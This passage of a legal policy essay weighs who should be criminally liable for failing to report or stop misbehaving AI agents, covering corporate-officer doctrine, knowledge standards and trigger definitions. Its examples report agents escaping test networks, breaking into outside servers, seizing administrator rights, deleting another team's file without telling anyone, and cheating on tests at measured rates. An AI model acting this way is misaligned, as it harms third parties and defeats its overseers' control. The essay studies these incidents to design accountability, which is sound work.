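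Paul Ohm, whose Senate testimony combined several of these approaches, told Liu that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law". He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That is easier to defend than strict liability for everything, but it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Consumer protection law might cover some failures to disclose incidents, for instance if a company broke a promise to its customers to disclose them.

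Regulatory fines are the closest fit for companies that fail to report. A regulator can fine a company for missing a deadline without proving what anyone was thinking, and Slabe, who opposes strict liability for serious crimes, accepts it for breaches of this kind. The engineer would not risk prison, so she would have less reason to avoid the job or hide her own delay. Basing fines on turnover would answer the complaint that $1 million is trivial. But fines would do less to deter an executive who expects to leave before the regulator finds out.

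Licensing would let a regulator threaten a much larger penalty than a fine. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* proposed that an independent body license companies developing sophisticated models, on conditions that included programmes for reporting incidents. A regulator could require monitoring before anything went wrong, so a company that chose not to look for misbehaviour would be breaking its licence. But withdrawing a licence from a company with hundreds of millions of users over one late report would be grossly disproportionate, and companies would know it. The regulator would also need smaller penalties, such as fines.

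ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes two more options, which assign less blame in exchange for more information or faster compensation. The first gives companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose what they do. This might persuade companies to look harder for misbehavior, but immunity would be difficult to justify for a company that knew about a break-in and let it continue. The second pays victims from a compensation scheme without deciding who was at fault. This would help victims but wouldn't give anyone much reason to report misbehavior.

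The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
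- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This is a reasonable outline of a duty to monitor, and the board committee would make it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and none of the four layers involves telling the government or a victim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu.

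Ten days later, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stanciuc reports. The administration evidently decided that it needed the reports, but no federal statute yet sets a deadline for filing them or a penalty for failing to file.

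## Choosing who can be prosecuted

The case for prosecution is strongest against managers and senior officers who know that an AI agent is dangerous and have the authority to deal with it, and against the company that developed the agent. It is weaker against on-call engineers, and weaker still against private users and outside evaluators. These groups differ in how much they are likely to know and how much they can stop.

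| Candidate | What they can know | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | The alert and the transcript behind it, within minutes, but often not what other teams have seen | The run she is watching, if her account allows it |
| Her manager | Whatever staff tell him, usually in summary | That run and any others his team controls |
| Senior officer | Reports from several teams, often late | All testing |
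| Developer company | Everything in its logs and its employees' heads, if someone puts it together | Any model on its own computers |
| Business using the agent | What the agent does with the business's own accounts and data | Its own use of the agent |
| Private user | The request, the result and perhaps a list of steps | Usually one session |
| Outside evaluator | Transcripts of the tests it runs or reviews | Tests on its own machines |

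### The engineer and her manager

The engineer is most likely to spot misbehaviour in time to stop it. If the law excluded engineers, nobody might be responsible during the hours when an agent does most of its damage. But an engineer usually sees only one alert from one run. For example, the OpenAI staff who investigated the June alert may not have known that another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier.

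Including her could also be unfair. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Operational Agency* that when an autonomous system fails, liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. They give the Tempe crash as an example.

A legislature that includes the engineer should therefore define her role narrowly. If the offence covered everyone with the power to end a run, it would reach system administrators who have the right permissions but no involvement in the test. A better definition would cover only people the company has assigned to run or watch the agent. If a company responded by assigning nobody, the duty could fall on whoever approved the run.

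The manager hears about the alert second-hand. If the engineer writes "agent noisy on the network, probably the test again", the manager doesn't learn much. But he can overrule a researcher who wants to keep the run going, and he may have decided how many people would be working that night. If he gets a clear warning and lets the run continue, he is more to blame than the engineer. He should have a defence if he honestly relies on bad advice. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that nobody needed to stop the run, so a manager who accepted that advice would have had a good defence.

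If the engineer's duty ends when she tells her manager, his could end when he tells his own boss, and so on up the company. The law has to specify where this chain ends. The nuclear industry's rules offer a model, since they require a responsible officer to notify the government.

### Senior officers who did not know

A senior officer can halt every test and pay for better monitoring, but may be the last to learn of a problem. American food and drug law deals with this through the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which can hold officers guilty of violations they knew nothing about. The leading early case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

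Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or adulterated. The jury couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich. Nobody claimed that he had known about the shipments. The Court upheld his conviction five to four. It reasoned that customers couldn't protect themselves, so Congress had put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

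The Court refused to say which employees this phrase covers, calling any attempt to define it "too treacherous". A dissenting justice replied that guilt is personal, and that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to convict officers who had done nothing themselves. A legislature writing a new law on AI agents can answer the second point by naming the positions the law covers.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a much larger company. Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive than they were already doing. But the Food and Drug Administration had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in the Philadelphia warehouse,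 and largely the same people were responsible for both.

The Court reinstated his conviction. It held that responsible officers must look for violations, fix them, and set up measures to prevent them. An officer has a defence if he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

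Dotterweich's fines came to $1,500 and Park's to $250. Prison sentences are more controversial. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) concerned Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an Iowa egg company. In 2010, its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Prosecutors accepted that they had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

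Business groups supported their appeal. *U.S. Chamber urges Eighth Circuit to reject prison sentence for corporate officers* (2015) points out that the Supreme Court had allowed fines under the doctrine but had never approved imprisonment without fault. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the sentences by two votes to one. The main opinion found that the DeCosters had negligently failed to prevent the outbreak, and that three months was short enough for an offence that doesn't require a guilty mind. A second judge agreed only because they had been negligent. He thought imprisoning people merely for their position in a company would raise serious constitutional concerns. The dissenting judge believed any prison sentence without a guilty mind was unconstitutional.

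The main opinion treated a one-year maximum for a misdemeanour as acceptable, contrasting it with a felony with a two-year maximum, which another court had considered too serious. A legislature that wants sentences as long as those of the Gree executives would therefore probably have to require prosecutors to prove a guilty mind.

Under a similar rule for AI, prosecutors could charge the officer responsible for sealing OpenAI's test network without proving that he had heard about the agents' message board, so officers would gain nothing by avoiding bad news. If the chief executive refused an officer's request for more monitoring staff, the officer might count as powerless, but the chief executive would not.

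The DeCosters had already rid their Maine farms of salmonella by following consultants' advice, so the court could say what they should have done in Iowa. The comparison with food is imperfect because nobody has an equally dependable method for keeping a capable agent within its limits. An officer could follow the best available practice and still be in charge when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Park doesn't require officers to do the impossible, but a jury would have to work out what was possible from conflicting expert evidence. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep penalties low when officers didn't know about the danger.

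### How a company can know something

A company can only know things through people, and the law has several ways of deciding whose knowledge counts.

Under the American rule, known as respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty if any employee commits a crime within the scope of their job and intends to benefit the company. An engineer who leaves a misbehaving agent running because her team needs the results may well meet this test. If she leaves it running only because she wants to go back to sleep, the company can argue that she didn't intend to benefit it.

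England has a narrower rule about whose crimes count against a company. Until recently, prosecutors generally had to prove that the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the crime, which in practice meant a member of the board. Since 29 June 2026, a company has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that this depends on a person's real influence rather than their job title. The head of testing at an AI company might qualify as a senior manager, but the on-call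 engineer almost certainly would not.

In other ways the English rule is harsher. The manager need not have intended to benefit the company, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. If Parliament made it a crime for individuals to stay silent about a dangerous agent, a company could be guilty whenever one of its senior managers committed that crime, even without a separate corporate offence. How often this would happen is uncertain. A similar rule has applied to economic crimes since December 2023, but prosecutors had brought no cases under it as of May 2026, according to Slaughter and May.

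Both rules require one person who committed the whole offence. The theory of collective knowledge removes part of this requirement by adding together what different employees know. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The law required the bank to report these withdrawals to the government, but it failed to report 31 of them.

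The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted the two head tellers. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that big companies divide up their work and shouldn't escape liability just because no single employee understood the full significance of the information.

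The bank's lawyers objected that this allowed the jury to convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". That is a problem if the offence is meant to punish knowing silence, because two employees who each know half of something may both be innocent. Other courts have been more sceptical of collective knowledge. In a 2010 civil case against the defence contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected its use to prove that a company had knowingly made false claims.

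The Bank of New England case is also weaker authority than people sometimes assume for convicting a company in which nobody knew enough to realise that anything was wrong. The offence required wilfulness, so adding together what different employees knew was not enough. Prosecutors also had to prove either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew about the rule and had once decided not to report the customer because he was "a good customer".

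### When two teams each see part of the problem

In a simplified version of what happened at OpenAI between late May and early July, one team sees agents getting onto the internet without permission. Six weeks later, another team finds that agents have taken over an internal server. Neither team learns what the other has seen.

Whether the company "knew" depends partly on what the offence requires. If the crime is knowingly failing to report an agent that has left its test network, anyone on the team that saw the internet access knew enough. Prosecutors might be able to use the ordinary American rule without combining what different employees knew. In England, they would still need a senior manager who had heard about it and stayed silent.

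The result changes if the crime requires knowledge that the agents could take over other people's servers. One team knew that the agents could get out, and the other knew that they could seize a server. Under the American and English rules, the company is probably not guilty, because no individual had put the two facts together. Under a collective knowledge rule, the jury would combine what the two teams knew and treat it as the company's knowledge.

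If the offence also requires wilfulness, the prosecution would have to explain why the teams hadn't shared the information. A company where an employee forgot to fill in a shared incident log has been careless, while one whose managers discouraged teams from writing incidents down looks much more flagrantly indifferent. The published evidence doesn't establish which description is closer to what happened at OpenAI.

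Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a trigger that one employee can observe. They could also require companies to keep a single record of incidents and make an officer responsible for reading it. Information that reaches the officer would then count as the company's knowledge, which is easier to defend than attributing to the company everything that any employee knows.

### Offences that do not require anyone to know

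Two proposals for corporate liability avoid the search for a knowing employee altogether. Slabe would create a new offence of failing to prevent harm. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- An AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. The system's own knowledge or intentions don't matter.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it internally counts as deployment, so unreleased models under test are covered.

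The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence.

His model is section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which took effect in September 2025, according to Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025). A large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The penalty is a fine.

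Under section 199, prosecutors must still prove that a person committed fraud. An AI agent can't commit a crime, so Slabe's one major change to this model is to replace the underlying crime with harm.

He acknowledges that the result is in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. This is tougher on defendants than Park, where an officer only has to produce some evidence that he was powerless. An American company would probably argue that the offence really punishes lack of care, so the prosecution should have to prove it. The reversal is easier to accept when the defendant is a company facing a fine than when it is a person facing prison.

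Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would adapt existing law instead. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) warned that companies would become increasingly immune from liability as algorithms took over decisions from employees. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) looked to corporate law for a way around the problem that, legally, only people act. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for criminal or civil harm the algorithm causes, just as it would be for a human employee.

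Under this approach, OpenAI could be liable for breaking into Hugging Face even if nobody on its staff knew what the agents were doing. But a company might argue that it no longer had substantial control over an agent that had escaped. The best reply is that the company designed the test, supplied the computers and could have ended the run. The company might also argue that agents cheating on a test were not trying to benefit it, just as an employee who fakes her exam results is not trying to benefit her employer.

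Slabe has three objections to the employee approach. It ignores the quality of a company's safeguards, so a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. Prosecutors would have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour, which could be expensive to prove. They would also still have to fit what the agent did into the definition of an existing crime. The first objection seems the strongest. The second is less persuasive for the Hugging Face attack, which hundreds of agents joined.

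*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets demanding criteria for rules that make companies liable for algorithms, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption. It concludes that most available models fail to meet them.

Both proposals give companies a reason to watch their agents, because not knowing is no defence. But neither depends on whether somebody knew and chose to do nothing, which is what makes silence seem criminal. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* suggests that AI may eventually push the law towards holding companies accountable, with managers' personal fault playing only "a marginal role". A manager who hid a break-in could then keep his job while shareholders paid the fine. Slabe replies that a conviction also damages officers' careers and reputations. That may be true of a chief executive, but it is less likely to worry a manager who is never named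 at the trial.

Slabe's offence is also about preventing harm, not reporting it. If an agent escaped despite a company's excellent safeguards, the company could tell nobody and still have a complete defence. If the agents caused less harm than the threshold, there would be no offence, even if staff had watched them misbehave for weeks. A legislature that adopted his proposal would still need a separate duty to report, and probably an offence for individuals who deliberately hide what they know.

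### Businesses, users and evaluators

A business that buys an agent chooses its task and what it can access. The business may also be the first to receive complaints, and it can cut off the agent's access to the business's accounts. But it usually can't change the model or see whether other customers have the same problem. Slabe's offence covers a company that developed and deployed the system, so a hospital that bought its billing agent would apparently be exempt.

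That seems too generous to a large company that knows its agent is inside somebody else's network and lets it continue. But a law that covered every business would include florists and dentists who don't know how to read an agent's logs. One compromise would be a size threshold like the one in Section 199, which applies only to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. A similar threshold would exempt most small firms, but developers should be covered whatever their size, since a small start-up can build a dangerous agent.

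Private users are poor candidates for a duty to report. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it doesn't prove that he knew what they would do. Even a user who sees a list of the agent's steps may not understand them. Evidence from child protection also suggests that the public's reports are weaker where everyone must report. The argument for including users is that some will understand what the agent is doing and keep quiet because they like the results. But a user who learns that his agent has broken into a website and tells it to carry on has done more than fail to report, and hacking law may already cover that.

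Outside evaluators are a harder case. They are trained to recognise misbehaviour and may find it before the developer does, as two of OpenAI's testing partners apparently did. A legal duty could also override a confidentiality agreement that would otherwise stop them from telling the government.

Evaluators depend on developers for access. If evaluators risked prosecution for misjudging a transcript, small nonprofits might give up the work, and developers might prefer evaluators who ask to see less. An evaluator that runs an agent on its own machines can end the test, so it should have the same duties as any other operator. One that only reads transcripts afterwards can't stop the agent. The law need only require it to tell the developer's responsible officer, with a civil penalty if it doesn't.

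## Choosing what the person must have known

An offence of "knowing that an AI agent is misbehaving" has to specify what the person must know. The phrase covers at least five facts, and an honest engineer can know some of them without knowing the others. It would probably be fairest to hold an individual liable only if she knew the agent had crossed a specific boundary and she had been told beforehand that the law required a report. Prosecutors would rarely win if they also had to prove that she knew how dangerous the agent was, but if a faint suspicion were enough, she would have to report almost everything.

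### Five facts she could get wrong

The engineer who sees the alert at 2.04 could be honestly mistaken about any of these:

- What the agent did. She swipes the alert away without reading it, so she doesn't know that the agent has connected to an outside server.
- Whether it was allowed. She knows about the connection but thinks this particular run has internet access.
- Whether it was dangerous. She knows that the agent broke its limits but thinks it is only downloading a public file.
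- Whether it was still going on. She thinks the firewall has already cut the agent off.
- Whether the law required her to act. She has never heard of the offence.

Each fact the prosecution has to prove gives the defendant another possible defence. Whether the behaviour was still going on matters mainly for a failure-to-stop offence. Nobody can stop an agent that has already finished, but a break-in that ended an hour ago still needs to be reported.

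People can easily be wrong about what an agent is allowed to do. On OpenAI's research network, the rules on internet access varied from run to run, and some agents were allowed to browse through a controlled cache. The agents built their first message board using credentials the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A responder who saw an agent log in with a valid password might not have realised anything was wrong.

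### How far "knowingly" reaches

If a statute makes it a crime to "knowingly fail to report an agent's unauthorised access", it isn't obvious whether the engineer must know that the access was unauthorised. Three Supreme Court decisions suggest that she must.

In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the co-owner of a Chicago restaurant bought food stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired food stamps in a way the rules didn't authorise. Prosecutors argued that he only had to know he was acquiring them. The Court held that he also had to know the purchase was unauthorised, because otherwise the law could punish someone who received food stamps in the post by mistake. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he had read the regulations, and they could rely on circumstantial evidence, such as one of the sales taking place in a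 back room. The equivalent evidence against the engineer might be a message to a colleague saying "it's not supposed to be able to do that".

*Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a man with an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun. He said it had never done so for him. The statute didn't mention any state of mind, but the Court required prosecutors to prove he knew about the feature that made the rifle a machine gun. They didn't have to prove he knew he had to register it. The Court reasoned that many people own guns innocently and that the offence carried up to ten years in prison. Many people use AI agents innocently too, so Congress probably couldn't create a serious strict liability offence just by leaving out the word "knowingly".

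The third case, *Ruan v. United States* (2022), involved doctors accused of prescribing drugs without a proper medical purpose. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute controlled drugs "except as authorized". The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence that he was authorised, prosecutors must prove he knew or intended that he was acting without authorisation. It rejected the government's suggestion that his belief had to be objectively reasonable. Under a similar AI law, an engineer who sincerely but foolishly believed that the test rules allowed the agent onto the internet would have a defence. But the more foolish the belief, the less likely a jury would be to accept that she held it.

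These decisions interpret statutes rather than the Constitution, so Congress could write a different rule. It could punish someone who knows that an agent has entered another company's computer "whether or not she knows that the access was unauthorised". But that rule would also punish an engineer who had good reason to think the other company had agreed to the test. A better solution is to choose a boundary so clear that anyone who knows the agent crossed it will almost always know that it shouldn't have.

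### People who have never heard of the duty

Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. The main exception for people charged with failing to act comes from *Lambert v. California* (1957). Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Virginia Lambert had lived there for more than seven years without registering, and said she didn't know she had to. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that her conduct was entirely passive and that nothing about living in a city would prompt a person to ask about registering. The Constitution therefore required proof that she knew, or probably knew, about the duty.

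Courts have read *Lambert* narrowly, and it would rarely help a professional in a regulated industry. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a company shipping dangerous acids could be guilty without knowing about the labelling rule it had broken, because anyone who handles such things should expect regulation. An engineer who tests hacking agents at a large AI company is much closer to the acid shipper, while a florist whose booking agent accesses someone else's database is closer to Lambert.

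A legislature can largely avoid the problem by requiring companies to explain the duty to staff before their first on-call shift and to keep a signed record. The alert could also include a reminder. This costs very little and gives prosecutors evidence that an employee knew about the duty. It also stops a company that never trained its staff from leaving them to take the blame.

Another way to guarantee notice is to require that she acted "wilfully". Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, quote a federal appeals court's explanation that a person acts knowingly if she knows the relevant facts, and wilfully if she also knows that her conduct breaks the law. The consumer product law that sent the Gree executives to prison requires both. Loh had put his knowledge of the duty in writing, so wilfulness wasn't hard to prove. It would be harder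 to prove for AI, where lawyers can't agree on whether some incidents are reportable at all. An engineer who asked the legal department and got the wrong answer would normally, and rightly, have a good defence. The company should not have the same defence if its lawyers gave her that answer to keep the incident quiet.

### Muted alerts and unread logs

Someone who carefully avoids learning a fact can be treated as though she knew it. The leading statement of this rule comes from a dispute over deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company copied a French rival's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents without telling him that it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that this amounted to wilful blindness, which has two parts:

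- The person believes that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
- She takes deliberate action to avoid learning it.

*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court based the test on criminal law, and courts have since used it in criminal cases. The test is harder to meet than recklessness.

Suppose the engineer mutes the alert channel at the start of her shift because it produces 40 false alarms a night. She has deliberately avoided information, but she isn't wilfully blind, because she doesn't believe that a break-in is probable. She would be wilfully blind if she saw the headline "agent active on external host", thought it was probably true, and muted the channel to avoid finding out. The result is less clear if she thought it was probably true but fell asleep without opening the alert. She held the necessary belief, but failing to open an alert is hardly a deliberate action.

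The Model Penal Code would cover the sleeping engineer. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact is true as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it isn't, and it doesn't require any act of avoidance. This seems a better rule for an offence that punishes inaction, since it would be odd to convict her for muting the alert and acquit her for ignoring it. But prosecutors would have to prove how probable she thought the break-in was, and a log of when she saw the headline doesn't show that.

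Neither version does much about unread logs. Anthropic's staff thought their test machines were offline, so they didn't believe a break-in was probable. A company with a year of unread transcripts may think they probably contain something bad, but that general belief isn't knowledge of a particular event.

### Knowledge, recklessness or reasonable grounds to suspect

An example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose an on-call engineer receives 100 alerts about possible escapes in a month, and five are genuine. Each alert takes half an hour to check properly.

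If the offence requires knowledge, she commits no crime until she realises that a particular alert is genuine. If it requires recklessness, a jury has to decide whether ignoring a 5% chance of an escape was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Ignoring that chance might well be a gross departure if the agent was working near a hospital's computers, but probably not if the worst it could do was read a colleague's file.

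If reasonable grounds to suspect are enough, she should report all 100. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that suspecting something means thinking there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is true. A 5% chance meets that test. The authorities would get 95 false reports along with the five genuine ones, and the false ones would be like the defensive reports that some banks file.

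In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), prosecutors used a terrorism law that refers to "reasonable cause to suspect" to charge a couple who had sent money to their son in Syria. The UK Supreme Court held that the couple could be guilty even if they had suspected nothing, but that the jury had to judge the case on the information the couple had. Under a similar AI law, the engineer could be guilty if she read a clear alert and failed to understand it, but not because of a transcript she never opened. This standard would still reward people for not looking, while being much harsher on those who do.

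Peterson and Nolette instead ask who is guilty when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. In one of their examples, a small trading firm tells its agent to obey securities law, but someone has trained it on an old version of the statute book. The agent concludes that spoofing (placing orders it intends to cancel, in order to move the price) is legal, and does it on a large scale. As with the hospital's billing agent, nobody at the firm knows. Treating the agent as an employee might not help prosecutors, since the agent's reasons may be impossible to establish.

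Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could lower the mental element of some crimes to gross negligence or negligence, or remove it altogether. In the meantime, they expect prosecutors to rely more on civil laws, some of which allow double or triple damages. Lowering the mental element would be reasonable for companies, but it is harder to justify for an individual accused of doing nothing, because a negligent omission involves neither an act nor any awareness of danger. Peterson and Nolette themselves point to court decisions that generally forbid imprisoning people without some personal blame.

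A failure-to-report offence avoids much of the difficulty they describe, because it depends on what the engineer knew about the agent rather than what the agent intended. But copying California's category of models that deceive their developer into the offence would bring the difficulty back.

Peterson and Nolette also expect jurors' understanding of "knowingly" to change as agents become familiar. That may happen, but people deciding whether to call the authorities shouldn't have to guess how far it has changed. A fairer law would set a separate standard for each fact. Failure to report could require knowledge that the agent crossed the boundary, with no need to prove anything about danger. Failure to stop could require the same knowledge plus recklessness about serious harm.

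A company's own rules can be stricter than this. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is a sensible workplace rule, because an unnecessary pause only wastes time, but it would be far too strict a test for sending somebody to prison.

### Three ways to define the trigger

The trigger is the event that the engineer has to know about. A statute might define it in one of these ways:

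- Any unauthorised act: "an AI agent takes an action that its operator has not authorised."
- Crossing a boundary: "an AI agent gets past a rule or technical control that keeps it out of a network, computer or account, or enters a computer or account belonging to someone other than its operator without permission."
- Serious risk: "an AI agent creates a serious risk of death, injury, major property damage or disruption of an essential service."

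Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that a criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it prohibits and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The California law in that case required people wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification, which in practice left the police to decide which identification qualified.

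A law that covered any unauthorised act would probably do badly on both points. During training, an OpenAI agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website that offered no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Nobody had told it to do that or forbidden it. OpenAI rewarded the result, and concedes in its report that shortcuts can be "the desired behavior" and that the line is difficult to draw. Engineers can't be expected to draw it under threat of prosecution. Since almost every agent eventually does something unauthorised, prosecutors could also choose whom to charge.

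If the crime required only knowing that an agent had broken its company's rules, a company that gave its agents detailed rules would create more violations, and more potential crimes for its staff, than one that told its agents to use their judgement. This would discourage companies from writing detailed rules.

The boundary trigger is much clearer, because an engineer can usually tell whether an agent has entered somebody else's computer. It covers the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three that Anthropic found. The Anthropic cases count even though the company had set no limit on where Claude could look, because the victims hadn't given permission. OpenAI plans to use similar events as internal triggers for escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and third parties' security controls. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating in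 its tests when the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

The boundary trigger would still leave awkward cases. Anyone could edit the German wiki, so it isn't clear that agents needed permission to post there. An agent that collected public census data would trigger the offence if its operator had barred it from the internet, even though it harmed nobody. The statute could exclude reading public web pages, but then it would need to cover agents that write to them. The boundary trigger also wouldn't cover an agent that burns out a transmission line while doing the job its operator gave it.

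The serious risk trigger would cover that agent, and it would probably survive a constitutional challenge for vagueness. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing law that referred to a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime and estimate how risky it was. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a risk standard to a person's actual conduct. But the engineer would find the trigger hard to apply in a few minutes, since even two experts with a week to study a transcript might disagree about the risk. Serious risk therefore works better as an extra requirement for convicting someone of failing to stop an agent than as the trigger for a duty to report one.

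### How many events each trigger would produce

The number of reportable events depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, without telling anyone.

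If a company runs 100,000 agents a day and they cheat as often as they did in these tests, it will have 800, 8,000 or 62,800 events a day, depending on which rate applies. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 8, 83 or 654 people working full-time.

A narrower trigger would reduce the numbers a lot. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users posted online about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 6.6% of them as unauthorised access. It rated the harm as severe (critical or irreversible) in 3.4% of the complaints and negligible in 40.7%. The table applies those shares to the Gray Swan rates.

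| Cheating rate | Any unauthorised act | Unauthorised access (6.6%) | Severe harm (3.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 800 a day | about 53 | about 27 |
| 8.0% | 8,000 a day | about 530 | about 270 |
| 62.8% | 62,800 a day | about 4,100 | about 2,100 |

These figures are useful only for comparing the triggers. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a misnamed file, so the share of severe cases is probably too high. A serious-risk trigger would also cover near misses, which the last column leaves out.

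The bigger problem is that rates measured in tests can differ from rates in deployment. OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get, and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If cheating also fell a hundredfold, 8,000 events a day would become 80. But OpenAI's result came from preliminary experiments on one kind of behaviour, and companies often switch safeguards off when they test new models, as OpenAI had when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

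Rates can also rise because agents copy one another's cheating, as Vaid (2026) found in experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, 2,000 of 100,000 agents would cheat if none had a cheating neighbour, and 44,000 would if all did. Marking a cheat as rejected didn't reliably stop others from copying it. An on-call engineer might therefore have a quiet month and then get thousands of related alerts in one night. A statute should let her report them together as one event.

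Any count also depends on how much the monitor catches, so a company that buys a better monitor will seem to have worse agents even if their behavior hasn't changed. UK AISI treats its own cheating rates as minimums because its automated monitor misses some cases. NIST, the American standards institute, likewise warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

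### OpenAI's decisions under each standard

No offence of this kind existed in 2026, so nobody at OpenAI could have committed it. But the company's decisions in May, June and July show how much would depend on the offence's wording. The table assumes the boundary trigger and shows what the public record supports.

| Decision | Knowledge that agents had crossed a boundary | Recklessness about serious harm | Reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm |
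|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees agents on the internet | Likely, if the team realised that the access was forbidden | Unknown | Arguable |
| 27 June: on-call staff advise that the run can continue | Likely for OpenAI's own network, with no evidence for outside systems | Unknown | Fairly strong |
| 5–7 July: responders fix the takeover and testing resumes | Clear for OpenAI's own server | Harder to show, because they fixed the flaws first | Strong |

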